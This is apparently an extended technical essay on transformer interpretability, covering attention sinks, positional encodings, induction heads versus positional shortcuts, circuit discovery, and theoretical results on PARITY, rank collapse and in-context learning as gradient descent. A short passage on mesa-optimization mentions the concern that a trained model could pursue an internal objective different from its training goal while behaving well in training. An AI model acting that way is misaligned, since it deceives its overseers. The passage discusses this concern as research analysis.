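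### What sinks are for

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists many explanations of why models learn sinks. Three of them are easy to compare by writing a head's output in two parts. If the head gives the first position a weight of $a$, and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the values at all other positions, then the output before multiplication by $W_O$ is

$$a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,\bar v.$$

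One explanation is that when a head has no useful token to attend to, it can put its attention on the sink, which adds little to the output because the value $v_1$ is close to zero. The absence of sinks under sigmoid attention supports this, as does Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax, which lets heads attend to nothing. Gu and colleagues similarly describe the sink as a bias on the keys that stores surplus attention without contributing to the output.

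Barbero and colleagues emphasize the factor $1-a$ instead. Every attention layer averages information across positions, and repeated averaging can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. A large $a$ slows this by reducing what each position takes from the others. In their upper bound on how much one token can influence another, each route through the layers contributes in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. If sinks cut every weight on a route with three attention steps to a fifth, the product falls to 1/125 of its former value.

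The account correctly predicts that models trained on longer texts have more sinks. Among the small models, those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost none, even though every model was trained on 5 billion tokens in total and reached a similar loss. The account also fits the higher sink rates in larger Llama models. But both findings could have other explanations. Larger models may have more specialized heads that are idle most of the time, and long texts may give heads more irrelevant tokens to avoid.

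Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much more without BOS, as over-mixing predicts. But removing the token may have damaged the model in other ways, as it did in the small model that always had BOS first. Their bound also makes simplifications like those in the 2021 paper, treating the attention patterns as fixed and leaving out normalization.

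The remaining explanation is that $v_1$ acts much like a bias. The value at the first position may be small but nearly the same for every text, in which case $a\,v_1$ adds an almost fixed vector to the head's output. "The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation" cites evidence that massive activations don't form when attention layers have explicit trainable biases. If this explanation is right, replacing $v_1$ with zeros would remove something later layers rely on, while replacing it with its average would do little harm.

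These explanations are compatible, since one head can idle, limit mixing and add a constant at the same time. Some evidence suggests that sinks also carry information about the input. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes structured, global information that affects the model's output. If that holds more widely, researchers can't safely discard the first position as empty.

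Peng and colleagues tried two changes that help a sink form earlier. The first was to stop training the model to predict the token after BOS, so that the BOS position doesn't have to represent anything about the text. The second was to reserve some entries of the residual stream for the first position and the rest for all other positions. Models with either change performed better than the standard transformer and about as well as models with gated attention, which lets a model scale down a head's output directly. Models therefore seem to benefit from a reliable way to turn heads off, such as a sink at the first position.

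## Leaving out position

The first position is an extreme case, but every position affects what a transformer computes. The 2021 equations mostly omit this and give each pair of tokens a single attention score, whether they are neighbours or a thousand tokens apart. This approximates the token part of GPT-2's first layer tolerably well, but in models with rotary encoding a pair has no single score, because the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Ignoring position has also caused problems in experiments on repetitive text, where a model can copy correctly by attending a fixed number of places back instead of matching tokens.

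### Three ways to encode position

GPT-2 adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at position $i$. If one ignores normalization, a first-layer head's score then has four terms:

$$(e_i+p_i)^{\top}W_{QK}(e_j+p_j) = e_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_j + e_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,p_j + p_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_j + p_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,p_j.$$

The first term is an entry in the 2021 QK table, the middle two combine a token with a position, and the last depends only on the two positions.

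Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models with fixed vectors made of sines and cosines of the position. Moving one token forward rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, so one matrix can turn any position's vector into the next one's. $W_{QK}$ can contain such a rotation, which lets even a one-layer model have a head that attends to the previous token. The toy models' attention scores have the same four terms, but no head can copy position vectors to another position because they are used only to compute queries and keys.

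Rotary encoding also keeps position out of the embeddings and the values, but it does so by changing the QK circuit itself.

| | GPT-2 | 2021 toy models | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position vectors in the residual stream | Yes | No | No |
| Heads can copy position vectors | Yes | No | No |
| QK matrix | The same at every distance | The same at every distance | Different at each distance |

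### A QK matrix for each distance

Rotary encoding is the dominant method in recent models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, according to Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*. It splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations remains:

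$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\left(W_Q^{\top}\,R_{j-i}\,W_K\right)x_j.$$

The matrix in the brackets takes the place of $W_{QK}$, and it changes with the distance between the tokens.

Suppose a head's query and key are both (1, 0), and each step along the text rotates them by one radian. The score is then the cosine of the distance, which is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1, −0.42 at distance 2 and −0.99 at distance 3. Someone who multiplied $W_Q^{\top}$ by $W_K$ and left out the rotation would get 1 at every distance, which is right only when a token attends to itself.

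The size of this error depends on the head, because the pairs rotate at different speeds. With 64 entries and the common base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00013. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair's contribution would fall only from 1 to 0.99. A head therefore has nearly the same table at every distance if it relies on slow pairs, but not if it relies on fast ones.

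The tokens also influence which distance a head prefers. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues rewrote the score of each pair in terms of lengths and angles. For a token $D$ places back, it is

$$\mu_q\,\mu_k \cos\left(\theta D - (\phi_k - \phi_q)\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\phi$ are the length and angle of the query or key before rotation, and $\theta$ is the rotation per step. If $\theta$ is one radian and the query's angle is 0, a key with an angle of 2 scores highest two places back, and a key with an angle of 5 scores highest five places back.

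*You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) points out that the strength of the preference also depends on the tokens. In the example with (1, 0), moving from distance 0 to distance 1 lowers the score by 0.46. If the key vector were twice as long, the same step would lower it by 0.92. In GPT-2, the purely positional term doesn't depend on the tokens, except through normalization.

To see whether this mixing harms a model, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained small transformers to find a letter in a string and then count a given number of places left or right. For the string QEOHoUbKfeSrMVNlCzXu, the letter z and the offset −3, the answer is N. The rotary model got 11% right, and a model with a modified encoding that keeps content out of the angles got 95%. On ordinary text the two encodings differed much less. At 774 million parameters, the rotary model had a perplexity of 15.85 and the modified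 one 15.45. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict.)

Interpretability researchers therefore can't apply the 2021 QK table to most current models. They also can't apply composition scores calculated from $W_{QK}$, or the newer tables that use features instead of tokens, since the entries in those tables depend on distance as well as the weights. QK attribution can account for distance because it explains one prompt at a time, and all the distances in that prompt are known.

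### Induction by arithmetic on positions

Elhage and colleagues knew that their choice of positional encoding ruled out a second algorithm for induction heads, which they mention in a footnote. Models can use this algorithm when they have position vectors in the residual stream. They call this kind of method "pointer arithmetic" because it treats positions as addresses. Rotary encoding would also have ruled it out, but would have led to what they called "distorted QK matrices".

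The online walkthrough *induction heads illustrated* has a diagram of an induction head that uses position. Suppose "urs" is at position 12, "ley" is at 13, and "urs" appears again at 40. A first-layer head at position 40 attends to the earlier "urs" and copies its position vector into the residual stream at 40. The query matrix of a second-layer head rotates that vector forward by one step. The result matches the key at position 13, so the head attends to "ley" and copies it.

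This circuit has no previous-token head, and its first-layer head affects the second-layer head through the query (Q-composition) instead of the key. But the second-layer head attends to the same token as in the standard mechanism, so the behavioural test on repeated random tokens gives the same result for both. Researchers would have to ablate the first-layer heads or trace what the queries and keys contain to tell the two mechanisms apart.

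According to the walkthrough, the position-based circuit seems to form less easily, largely because of details of the architecture. The 2021 models couldn't use this circuit, so studying them can't show how often GPT-2 does. The paper disclosed this limitation, so a reader who took K-composition to be the only way to build an induction head would be misreading it.

Some information about position can still enter the residual stream when position vectors are kept out of it. Because of the causal mask, a head that attends evenly to all the tokens available to it produces different outputs early and late in the text. The walkthrough says that models could in theory use this information for induction, but that its author knew of no evidence that they do.

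GPT-2 Small does recover position in this way for other purposes. Averaging its position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share a vector, hardly changes its output. Its most reliable previous-token head, in the fifth layer, still finds the previous token. That head relies on cruder heads in earlier layers, which give higher scores to later tokens but a low score to any token that matches the current one. The mask hides every token after the current one, and the current token scores low because it matches itself, so the previous token gets the highest score.

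A head that seems to attend purely by position can depend partly on comparing tokens. The later head has trouble when two neighbouring tokens are identical, and the description "attends to the previous token" gives no reason to expect this failure.

### Copying without matching

The opposite mistake is to take a positional rule for token matching. If a text repeats a block of six letters, the next letter is always the one five places before the current letter. A head that always looks back five places will predict the next letter as well as an induction head would.

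In one toy experiment, models learned 24-letter sequences made of a six-letter block repeated four times. A one-layer model with "smeared keys", which mix each token's key with the previous one, reached a test loss of 1.24, compared with 1.40 for a two-layer model. The one-layer model's weights and attention patterns suggested that two of its heads copied the letter five places back and the other two made recent letters less likely. This rule would fail on a block of any other length. The model also did badly on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, where its loss was 2.31. Because smeared keys are designed to make induction possible in one layer, the model's lower overall loss could naturally have been mistaken for evidence that it had learned induction.

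The experimenter then tested both models on two different blocks in a row, such as XYZRST followed by ABCDEF. The one-layer model slightly favoured repeating the second block (a loss of 0.73, against 0.99 for the first), as expected if it counts back five places. The two-layer model strongly favoured returning to the first block (a loss of 0.73, against 6.42 for the second). Induction could not predict the next letter there, since the last letter, F, had not appeared before. The two models had looked similar on the test set because every sequence in it had the same period.

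An experiment from June 2026 tested whether induction needs two layers or just two heads that run one after the other. It varied the block length between 16 and 48 tokens and used a vocabulary of 256. An ordinary one-layer model, whose two heads run in parallel, reduced its loss from about 5.7 to 2.8, which is like narrowing the choice from the whole vocabulary to about 16 tokens. From the loss alone, one would conclude that the model had learned a good deal about copying.

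But its induction score, which measures prefix matching, never rose above about 0.06. Both heads spread their attention over a broad region roughly one block back, which often included the right token. The model developed sharp attention to the right place when the heads ran in sequence within one layer, and so did a two-layer model.

A commenter objected that the data are periodic, so a model could solve the task by working out the block length and repeating the first block. The experimenter agreed, but replied that attention patterns, induction scores and ablations help identify the method a model uses.

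The induction score alone can't show that a head matches the current token. When text repeats a block of distinct tokens, the token after the earlier occurrence is always the block length minus one positions back. A head that somehow used the period to attend that far back would get a perfect score without matching the current token. The scores between pairs of tokens are better evidence, because identical tokens matched clearly in the two successful models but not in the parallel one. Text with irregular gaps between repeats would be a more direct test.

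In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) proved when training in a simplified setting produces an induction head and when it produces a positional shortcut. A special trigger token appears twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, the same number of irrelevant tokens, $\ell$, comes before the first trigger and between the answer and the second trigger. The answer is therefore at position $\ell+2$ and the second trigger at $2\ell+3$, so a model can find the answer from position alone with perfect accuracy. This shortcut fails when the two gaps differ.

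What matters is how varied the gaps are. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$, the key quantity is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 when there is only one gap length, about 0.14 when gaps are spread evenly from 10 to 19, and about 0.04 when they are spread evenly from 10 to 109. If $R$ is low enough, the model learns induction and handles unequal gaps; otherwise it learns the positional shortcut. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of different triggers, so with more triggers, the model needs more varied gaps to learn induction.

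The proof covers a one-layer model whose embeddings already contain the previous token and whose weight matrices are each trained in a single large step. Kawata and colleagues saw a similar change of method in experiments with standard training. Their result supports a more general form of the commenter's worry, since a model can solve a copying task perfectly without learning induction if its training data are too regularly structured.

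### Token and position in GPT-2's first layer

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, measured how much the 2021 table leaves out of a real model. They split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms, accounting for normalization. Four are the terms given above, each divided by the normalization scales of the two positions. The other two come from GPT-2's query bias. One depends only on the token that might receive attention, and the other only on that token's position.

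Kamoda and colleagues wanted to know how the model puts together words that the tokenizer has split. Earlier studies had found heads that attend from one fragment to another, but hadn't separated the effect of the tokens from a general preference for nearby positions. Kamoda and colleagues found both effects. In head 7, when the current token is "iens", the token-to-token term is highest for " sap" and second highest for "Al", out of 50,257 tokens, giving "sapiens" and "Aliens".

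The two purely positional terms favour nearby tokens. One rises almost steadily with position, and the other rises and falls in waves. Together they closely predicted head 7's average attention to the last few tokens in real text. They failed for head 1, where each token attends mostly to itself because the token-to-token term is largest for identical tokens. That term ranges from −47 to 127, while the positional comparison varies by only about 40. After division by $\sqrt{64}$, a difference of 40 still changes the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 150.

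The terms that mix a token with a position contributed little, so for this layer the 2021 table is a reasonable account of how tokens affect attention if one adds a separate preference for nearby positions and the token term from the query bias. The query-bias term had a large effect. In head 7, it favours rare tokens whatever the current token is (its correlation with token frequency is −0.68).

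This separation may hold only in the first layer, where the residual stream is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. It doesn't apply to rotary models, which have no position vector.

### A narrow cone of word vectors

Researchers also misunderstood the geometry of BERT and RoBERTa because of position. These two models read text in both directions and fill in missing words. Earlier work had found that their vectors for unrelated words point in similar directions, as if they lay in a narrow cone. In RoBERTa, the average cosine between the vectors of random words was above 0.5 in every layer after the first.

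*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) traced most of this to one or two coordinates. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of vectors. One such coordinate is enough to make the vectors appear to form a cone. If 767 entries are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and another entry is always 28, the cosine between two vectors will be about 0.51. When Luo and colleagues set the extreme coordinates to zero, the cone largely disappeared in both models.

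The same coordinates stand out in the models' position vectors. They also contributed more than others when a simple classifier predicted a word's position from its vector. Luo and colleagues then trained RoBERTa with and without position vectors, and the extreme coordinates appeared only in the version with them.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, since the model may lack extreme coordinates only because it learned so little. It reads in both directions, so it has no causal mask from which to recover token order without position vectors, and its perplexity was 354 instead of 4.3. Position vectors also can't be the whole cause in other models. Kaul and colleagues removed extreme coordinates from GPT-2 by changing only the optimizer, and Pythia 12B has them even though it uses rotary encoding instead of position vectors.

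Correcting the geometry doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, because it requires only setting the coordinates to zero. Doing so also made the vectors for the same word in different sentences more alike, so earlier studies could have overstated how much context changes a word's vector. Accuracy at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences rose by only about one percentage point, and results on three tasks that involved further training didn't change.

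### Circuits that treat every position alike

Wang and colleagues distinguished between positions when they worked out GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification by hand. Automatic methods usually combine positions instead. They score each connection between components at every position, add up its scores, and keep the connections with the highest totals. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that this causes.

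When the method adds up a connection's scores across positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. If a connection scores +10 at the second "John" and −9 at the last token, its total is 1, and the method may discard it. Adding up scores can also favour connections that have small effects at many positions. A connection that scores 1 at each of 15 positions gets a higher total than one that scores 10 at the only position where it matters.

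To measure the first error, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's connections on this task twice, once allowing cancellation within a prompt and once preventing it. Of the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. To measure the second error, they compared adding up the sizes of the scores with taking the largest one. The difference was 17.5% between methods and 3.6% between subsets. Roughly one in six of the top-ranked connections therefore depends on how the researcher combines scores across positions.

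Haklay and colleagues instead score each position separately and include the connections through which a head moves information between positions. This is difficult when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. They therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and combine scores within each span. A language model can propose and apply the spans, and the resulting circuits reproduced the original model's answers about as well as circuits based on human labels.

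The gain was largest on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. With orders of magnitude fewer connections, the new circuits matched the model about as often as the old ones. Part of that reduction is automatic, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each connection at every position. But the smaller circuits also show where each component matters, which the older ones don't. The method requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so it can't combine "Mary gave John a book" with "John got a book from Mary".

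## Theorems and constructions that hold only for stripped-down transformers

Measurements like those of Haklay and colleagues describe one model on particular tasks, while a theorem can cover every transformer of a certain design, at any text length. But designs simple enough for proofs usually lack parts that real models have. Three well-known results of this kind, on counting, stacking many attention layers, and learning from examples in a prompt, came with broader claims than their proofs support.

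### Confidence that fades with length

PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any symbol changes the answer, so a model has to use all of them. A two-state machine can solve PARITY by reading left to right and switching state at every 1. A transformer has no such running state and has to combine all the symbols in a fixed number of layers.

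In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that if each head attends only to its highest-scoring position (hard attention), no transformer of fixed size can recognize PARITY, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, at every length. Real models use softmax (soft attention), for which Hahn proved a weaker result, that changing one input symbol moves the final output by at most a constant divided by $n$, the length of the string.

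A head that attends evenly to $n$ symbols averages them, so each symbol counts for $1/n$. A head can also attend unevenly, but if its parameters are fixed, its scores stay between $-A$ and $A$ for some $A$, and no position can get an attention weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. With $A=2$, that limit is about 0.055 for 1,001 symbols and 0.00055 for 100,001. Later steps can magnify a small difference, but Hahn assumed that each step magnifies it by no more than a fixed factor (Lipschitz continuity). Two long strings that differ in one symbol therefore produce almost the same output, even though one has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number.

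Hahn's result for soft attention limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.01% never makes a mistake, although its cross-entropy is almost as bad as that of a coin toss. Hahn could not prove a limit on accuracy for soft attention, and explained that proving one as strong as the hard-attention result would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Hahn is less careful in the abstract, which states that self-attention cannot model languages like PARITY unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. In the discussion, Hahn concedes that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations".

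### A transformer that recognizes PARITY

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives hand-chosen weights with which a two-layer soft-attention transformer recognizes PARITY at every length. The model gives its answer at an extra token, CLS, placed before the string. Let $n$ be the number of tokens including CLS, and $k$ the number of 1s.

A head in the first layer attends evenly to every token, which gives $k/n$. The position encoding supplies $i/n$ at position $i$, so the MLP layer can compare the two. It writes $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. In the second layer, two heads at CLS read this mark, one giving more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The model subtracts one result from the other, and the sign of the difference shows whether $k$ is odd.

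When $n$ is even, the final logit is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. With $c=1$ and $n=100$, the logit is 0.00015 or −0.00015, and the correct answer gets a probability of 0.50004. The model is always right but barely confident, as Hahn's lemma predicts.

Layer normalization can restore the confidence. Suppose the model holds the pair $(s, -s)$. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $|s|$, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1) if $s$ is positive and (−1, 1) if $s$ is negative, however small $s$ is. The output weights can then make the logit as large as desired. This violates Hahn's assumption, because two almost identical inputs can give very different outputs. Chiang and Cholak therefore add a layer just before the last normalization that sets everything except such a pair to zero.

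The trick works fully only without the tiny constant $\epsilon$. Implementations add this constant to the variance, so the divisor is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, a first entry of 0.1 still becomes almost exactly 1, but one of 0.00015 becomes only about 0.05. Chiang and Cholak measured the effect on 1,000 random strings at each length.

| Version of the hand-built model | Cross-entropy per string |
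|---|---|
| No layer normalization | Quickly approaches 1 bit, the value for guessing |
| Layer normalization with $\epsilon > 0$ | Lower, but still rises towards 1 bit as strings get longer |
| Layer normalization with $\epsilon = 0$ | The same at every length, and as low as desired |

Only the textbook form of LayerNorm, with $\epsilon = 0$, breaks Hahn's lemma. Every implementation that Chiang and Cholak knew of uses a nonzero $\epsilon$, so the lemma still holds for models in use.

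Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as the hand-built solution, and tried many other settings, but never got a model to learn PARITY. One reason is that the solution is extremely sensitive to the weight that computes $k/n$, which has to be 1. If it were 1.01, a string with 100 1s would put the mark at position 101, and the model would give the wrong answer.

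The dilution that Hahn described also causes trouble on an easier task, deciding whether the first symbol of a string is a 1. Models trained on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000. A score high enough to give a token most of the attention among 10 tokens gives it little among 1,000. Multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the string's length, fixed this, and the models then generalized perfectly.

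When a translation model was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the same change raised its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. The change made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. Hahn's lemma therefore describes a real weakness, but the weakness appears as poor generalization to longer texts and is weak evidence about which patterns a transformer can recognize.

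### Attention that makes every position alike

The over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues described can erase differences completely. If two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each attends evenly to both, then both hold 0.5 after one layer, and no later attention layer can tell them apart. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network that has attention heads but no MLP layers. The network also has no skip connections, the additions that create the residual stream, so each layer's output replaces its input.

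Let the rows of $X_L$ be the vectors at each position after $L$ layers. Let $\text{res}(X)$ be what remains of $X$ after subtracting from every row the one vector that fits all the rows best. The theorem bounds the size of this remainder:

$$\lVert \text{res}(X_L) \rVert \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \text{res}(X_0) \rVert^{3^L},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $\beta$ limits the size of the weights. If the fraction is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007 in three layers. It falls so fast because the process feeds itself. As the vectors become more alike, so do their keys, which evens out the attention weights and makes the next vectors more alike still. In the end every row is the same and the matrix has rank one, so researchers call this rank collapse.

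Dong and colleagues say that skip connections prevent deep transformers from losing information in this way, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. With skip connections, one route from input to output bypasses every head and carries the input along intact. When they removed the skip connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, all three collapsed rapidly. The MLP layers did not seem to help in that test, but Dong and colleagues cautioned that removing the skip connections also gives those layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

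Their mistake concerned normalization. A section headed "Layer normalization plays no role" argues that LayerNorm's scaling can merge with the value matrix, which would turn the normalized network into another network of the kind the theorem covers. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, pointed out that this applies the scaling to the wrong side. LayerNorm rescales the vector at each position, which is a row of the matrix, so its scaling matrix $D$ comes first:

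$$\text{LN}(A X W_V) = D\,A\,X\,W_V.$$

It can't merge with $W_V$ in that position. The same obstacle keeps researchers from folding the normalization scale into the weights when they measure what a component does.

### What masks and normalization do to the collapse

Wu and colleagues also dropped the earlier proof's assumption that every position attends to every other, which holds for BERT but not for GPT models, because they use a causal mask. They proved that a network of attention heads without normalization still collapses if all the other positions can attend to one position, directly or through intermediate positions. Under a causal mask, all later positions can attend to the first token, so the result applies.

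A mask can slow the collapse, though. Suppose every permitted attention weight is at least $\delta$, and information needs $r$ layers to travel from the common position to the farthest one. Then after $t$ layers the differences are at most a constant times

$$(1-\delta^r)^{t/r}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and ten layers, this factor is 0.35 for $r=1$ and 0.95 for $r=2$. Attention limited to nearby tokens has a large $r$, so it preserves differences for longer, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' experiments on BERT.

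With normalization, whether the positions collapse depends on the value matrices. If these only rotate or reflect vectors, the positions still collapse under fairly mild conditions on the mask and the input. Other value matrices can prevent the collapse. Wu and colleagues give an example with two positions, each holding two numbers. The first position attends only to itself, and the second averages the two. In one version, the value matrix turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, 2a+b)$.

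Suppose the first position holds (0, 1), which the matrix doesn't change, and the second holds (−0.5, −0.87). The average of the two is (−0.25, 0.07), and the matrix turns this into (−0.25, −0.43). Normalization stretches it to length 1, which gives (−0.5, −0.87) again, so the two vectors stay different at any depth. Without normalization, the second vector would continue to (−0.13, 0.03), then (−0.06, 0.39), and would converge to (0, 1), the first vector.

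Wu and colleagues extended this to longer sequences and showed that, with suitable weights, a range of inputs never collapses. This refutes the claim that normalization plays no role, but it doesn't show that trained models rely on it in this way. In simulations, only a fairly small set of starting points led to the stable arrangements. LayerNorm alone stopped the collapse in randomly initialized BERT models, while in pretrained ones it helped together with other parts such as skip connections.

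Complete models such as BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT don't collapse. Their vectors kept full rank from layer to layer, although they pointed in increasingly similar directions. The mistake about normalization did little harm, because Dong and colleagues had already said that skip connections keep real transformers from collapsing.

### One attention head as one step of learning

Attention can also do something very similar to training. Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input vector $x_i$ with a numerical answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. A standard way to learn from the examples is to fit a linear model, which predicts $w \cdot x$, by minimizing the squared error:

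$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Gradient descent changes $w$ in the direction that reduces this error fastest. At $w=0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

A linear attention head skips the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, so its output is $\sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\,v_i$. If the query is $x$, the keys are $x_i$ and the values are $\frac{\eta}{N}y_i$, the two formulas are identical.

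For example, suppose the correct rule for an input $(a, b)$ is $2a+3b$, and the examples are (1, 0) with the answer 2 and (0, 1) with the answer 3. With $\eta/N = 1$, the head predicts 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5 for (1, 1), which is right. If the second example is instead (1, 1) with the answer 5, the head predicts 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5 for (0, 1) rather than the correct 3, because one step can't correct for examples whose inputs overlap.

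The softmax breaks this exact match. Its weights are positive and sum to one, so the head returns a weighted average of the values. The gradient step gives a negative weight to an example whose input points away from $x$, which softmax can't do. The match also requires each token to contain both an input and its answer, whereas in ordinary text a question and its answer are usually in separate tokens.

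von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, published this construction and tested whether training finds it. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, with new problems at every step. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. A model with weights halfway between the two had the same loss. The trained layer and the gradient step also agreed on inputs larger than any in training, where both did badly. This is unusually direct evidence, because it compares the weights as well as the answers.

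Theory helps explain such a close match. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one step of gradient descent. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) cites a related result in which the best solution is a preconditioned step, where a matrix adjusts the step's direction. A layer this simple has few ways to use the examples, so the match reveals less about layers that can use them in more ways.

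The match was less close in larger models. Trained models with several linear layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues had to let each step also transform the inputs to describe them. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls their extension to several layers "unfortunately unclear". Models with softmax attention and LayerNorm still resembled the construction after slight changes to the architecture, but less closely.

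### The step to mesa-optimization

According to the 2022 abstract, "trained Transformers become mesa-optimizers". Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of mesa-optimization in 2019 to describe a trained model that runs its own optimization process. Mesa-optimization worries alignment researchers because the internal process might pursue a different objective from the one the engineers trained for, and the model might behave well in training despite the difference.

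The linear attention layer fits the definition of an internal optimizer in a narrow sense, because training gave it a procedure that reduces an error. But the procedure takes a single step of fixed form, and its objective is to fit the examples in the prompt, which is what the engineers wanted. It doesn't search over plans or have aims that last beyond the prompt. The result shows that training can produce an internal optimizer, but gives no evidence about misaligned ones.

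von Oswald and colleagues also stated a much broader hypothesis, that in-context learning in transformers trained on sequences works by gradient descent on an internal objective. Their experiments had trained models directly to solve regression problems, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. They acknowledged this gap, and expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

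von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to real models. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of vectors, where each vector is a transformed, slightly noisy version of the one before. The transformation changes from sequence to sequence, so a model has to work it out from the earlier items. Some of the transformers had softmax attention, LayerNorm and MLP layers.

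Much of the account still held when these parts were present. The first layer learned to combine neighbouring items into the pairs that the construction needs, much as the previous-token head does for an induction head. The researchers also replaced single softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them, which barely affected predictions when the vectors had enough dimensions, except in the first layer. Leaving out the softmax was therefore a reasonable simplification for the later layers on these data.

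But the evidence for the complete models is less direct than for the single layer. As context grew, models with three and seven layers improved almost exactly as much as three and seven steps of a hand-designed optimization algorithm. The researchers could also use linear regression on the models' activations to estimate the quantities this algorithm would compute, and the estimates improved in later layers. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but a different procedure could give similar errors, and a model may contain a quantity without using it. von Oswald and colleagues call their result a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

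### Do ordinary language models learn this way?

As they note, their sequences are very different from language. They consist of continuous vectors and lack the deep hierarchical structure of text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) addresses the separate question of whether a model trained on ordinary text learns this way. One test is to reorder the examples. The sum in the formula doesn't depend on their order, so reordering them would not affect a model that took exactly one such step.

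*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) objects that reading examples in a prompt can't have the same layer-by-layer effect as fine-tuning on them. When a model reads a prompt, layer 5 can use only what layers 1 to 4 have computed. When engineers fine-tune the model by gradient descent, the change to layer 5 also depends on every later layer, because the error is calculated at the output and traced backwards. The paper also proposes a form of gradient descent in which the change to each layer doesn't depend on later layers.

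This objection applies mainly to the claim that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself as it processes text. It is weaker against the claim that some layers fit a small linear model to the examples, because fitting that model requires no information from later layers.

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the theory to include the softmax. It proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples in a prompt by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product $x_i \cdot x$ with a more general measure of similarity, called a kernel. The exponential of the dot product is one such kernel, and a softmax head already computes exponentials of its scores. This makes the proposal more plausible for standard attention than the linear version, but it is not evidence that language models use kernel gradient descent.

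### Weights built by hand and weights that training finds

A hand-built model proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them. Training produced the hand-built gradient step for linear attention but not the solution to PARITY. In a 2026 experiment on MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, training produced a different solution from the hand-built one.

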